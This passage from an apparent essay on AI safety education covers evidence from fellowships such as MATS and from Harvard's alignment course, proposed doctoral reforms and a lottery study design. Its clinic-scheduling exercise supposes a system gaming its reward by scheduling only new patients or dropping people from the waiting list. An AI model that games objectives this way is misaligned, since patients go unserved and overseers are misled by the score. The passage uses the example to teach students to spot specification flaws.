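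A before-and-after comparison gives slightly better evidence. Of the 342 people who joined one online alignment course, 18 were working on AI safety when they started, and 123 were doing so more or less full-time by early 2024. But AI safety was growing quickly, and people who sign up for an alignment course are more likely than most to enter the field anyway.

Companies also use fellowships to steer people toward particular problems. Anthropic has taken on more than 200 fellows since early 2025 to study questions it considers a high priority, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Its mentors now cover scalable oversight, control and model organisms. Funding and mentoring can therefore get people to spend several months on neglected topics, but their later work would be better evidence of a lasting change.

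### Comparisons with rejected applicants

To estimate a fellowship's effect, researchers need to compare its fellows' outcomes with those of similar people who didn't get in. An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published such a comparison, although most have the applications needed to make one.

In its selection analysis, MATS (2026) reports receiving about 2,200 applications for its summer programme. It used scores to narrow these to about 600 for mentors to review, and about 120 people got offers. Mentors almost never picked anyone from the lowest-scoring part of the 600, so passing the score cutoff barely changed an applicant's chance of a place. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would therefore show almost no difference, even if the fellowship greatly changed participants' careers.

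The 63 people on the waiting list would be a better comparison group, because they came close to getting an offer. Selection also involves a good deal of luck, since application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. People on the waiting list may therefore be quite similar to the fellows who only just got in. But with 63 people in each group, the study would reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more, so MATS would need to combine data from several years.

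In medicine, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 graduates who applied for research training at the US National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. They compared those who attended with similar applicants who had passed a first screening but didn't get a place. The trainees later published more and won more grants. The study also found that the training had a lasting effect on the direction of their research, as they adopted a style that connected laboratory work with medical practice.

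This is the best evidence here that training can change what people study. A place at the institutes was also a way to stay out of the Vietnam War, so some applicants probably had only a mild interest in research. That makes the result more relevant to reluctant students than any of the evidence from MATS. But the doctors spent years working in leading laboratories, which is very different from attending a weekly seminar. The institutes also didn't choose people at random, so those they chose may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

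The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting it. This is a large effect on careers, but taking a government job is different from choosing a research topic.

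Even a good comparison would leave out effects on other people. If a MATS fellow gets the only opening on an oversight team, someone equally good may have to work on something else. The fellowship would then have changed the fellow's career without increasing the number of people working on oversight.

### Proposals for doctoral training

A required course would reach students who would never apply for a seminar on alignment. It would also take up little of a doctorate that lasts several years. Harvard's students reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class. With 13 classes of two and three-quarter hours, that comes to about 107 hours, or less than three working weeks. But all the encouraging evaluations come from people who chose their course. Barak's course put little weight on grades and relied on students wanting to learn, which might not work if the course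 were required.

Teachers could instead add a session to courses that students already take. Every machine learning course covers loss functions, so it could also cover who chooses them. Dougherty argues that values enter a system through the choice of loss function, and suggests that whenever students turn one problem into another, they write a short comment naming something that gets lost. For example, a student who treats hiring as classification might notice that a company has no job performance data for the people it rejected. Dougherty proposes this for undergraduate theory courses, but it would suit graduate machine learning courses at least as well.

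A course could also have one group write an objective and another look for ways it could fail. Barak's students did the first half when they wrote specifications. The grid with food and water that Booth and colleagues used would suit this exercise because it has an exact measure of whether a reward works.

Suppose the task is to schedule appointments at a clinic. The clinic can see 50 patients a week, 50 new ones arrive each week, and ten have already waited more than 14 days. The first group gives the system a point for every patient seen within 14 days. The second group points out that the system can score a perfect 50 every week by scheduling only new patients. Seeing the ten who are already late earns no points, so the scoring gives it no incentive to schedule them.

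The first group might then subtract a point for each week anyone on the list waits beyond the limit. The second could reply that the system could now raise its score by removing people from the list when they miss a phone call. Eventually, the groups will disagree about whether an urgent new patient should go ahead of someone who has waited a month. They can't settle that by improving the formula, so they would have to talk to doctors and patients.

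Marking this exercise would itself be a specification problem. If the second group got a mark for each failure it found, it could submit 30 trivial ones, so a teacher would have to judge which mattered. There is no evidence yet that such an exercise changes what students research, but it would give them practice in something that most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study got wrong.

Joint supervision would last longer than any class. A student designing the clinic's system could have one supervisor in machine learning and another in medicine or systems engineering. In the 2024 MATS survey, 72% of respondents called mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The medical study also involved years of close contact with researchers. Both pieces of evidence suggest that the people a student works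 with may matter more than the lectures. But the student may have to satisfy two departments with different ideas of a good thesis, and a paper that impresses doctors may not help the student get a machine learning job.

Departments could also give thesis credit for evaluation work, including well-designed attempts that fail and studies that show an existing test is invalid. In the earlier credit calculation, a student who made three attempts at an oversight problem had a 34% chance of finishing with no success. If the department accepted half of the failed attempts as thesis chapters, the chance of finishing with neither a success nor an accepted chapter would fall to about 4%. This reform acts directly on incentives, and a department could adopt it without waiting for a conference to change its rules. However, employers might still ignore those chapters.

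### Objections

The most common practical objection is that degrees are already full. Dougherty, writing about theory courses, accepts that they are crowded but replies that an ethics module usually takes one session or less, and that machine learning courses have found room under similar pressure. A study cited in the same paper weakens that reply, since only 12% of the technical machine learning courses it examined had any ethics content. A single session is also unlikely to prepare anyone to write a thesis on oversight.

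Another difficulty is that the material dates quickly. Barak sometimes assigned papers published the same week, and the Fields Institute warns that topics may change during its course. *Introduction to ML Safety* came out before ChatGPT. If a department made particular methods compulsory, they might be outdated by the time the first students graduated. This is a reason to require skills that last longer, such as finding flaws in an objective or judging whether a test supports a claim.

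Teachers' ties to companies are harder to deal with. The Harvard syllabus names ten guest lecturers, eight of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and that putting lectures on YouTube discouraged controversy. Others thought the speakers were the best part, and 27 of the 29 students who answered felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. Barak disclosed his job at OpenAI in the syllabus and wrote that he would be pleased to see graduates work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. Company employees know a great deal about how their companies specify and check models, so excluding them would make a course worse. A second teacher with no such ties could help students question what they hear.

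If Holtman is right that other professions should do much of this work, universities might do better to teach lawyers and systems engineers about machine learning than to add a compulsory course for machine learning students. Barak's class was a small step in that direction because it included law students as well as scientists and engineers. One participant said this variety made it harder to form cohesive project groups. But people who specify systems at work face the same difficulty, and a class lets students practise dealing with it when little is at stake.

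### A study that could measure the effect

Staff could run the course lottery suggested at the start by removing applicants who aren't prepared, then drawing lots among the rest. Researchers would record each applicant's current topic and follow everyone, including those who didn't get in, for at least three years.

The main outcome should be the share of people whose next major project is about specification or oversight. The study shouldn't count all safety papers, because a course could move students from one popular safety topic to another. Judges who don't know who took the course should classify the projects. The sample should include preprints, thesis chapters and rejected papers, so that it covers students who chose a neglected problem but couldn't publish on it.

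Suppose 20% of students would choose such a project without the course and 30% would with it. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. No single seminar is that large, but ten universities could reach that number together if each had 60 qualified applicants for 30 places. If the course doubled the share to 40%, about 80 people in each group would be enough.

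People who lost the lottery might watch the lectures online, where most of Harvard's are open to anyone, and some winners would drop out. Both would make the course look less effective than it is. Researchers should still compare everyone who was offered a place with everyone who wasn't, because the students who finish a course are likely to be the keenest.

The same experiment could help separate the effects of training from those of incentives. Departments could give a random half of the lottery's winners and a random half of its losers a guarantee that a well-designed oversight project would count toward a thesis even if it failed. If the course changed students' topics without the guarantee, lack of knowledge was probably part of the problem. If the guarantee changed their topics without the course, the risk of getting no credit was probably part of it. If students changed topics only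 when they had both, reforming only training or only incentives would achieve little. An experiment with four groups would need more students than one with two, especially to detect whether the course and the guarantee worked better together.

A lottery among applicants can't show how a compulsory course would affect students who didn't want to take it. To test that, several departments could agree to introduce the same requirement in different years, in random order. Researchers could then compare students who had to take the course with students who started at the same time in departments that hadn't yet introduced the requirement.
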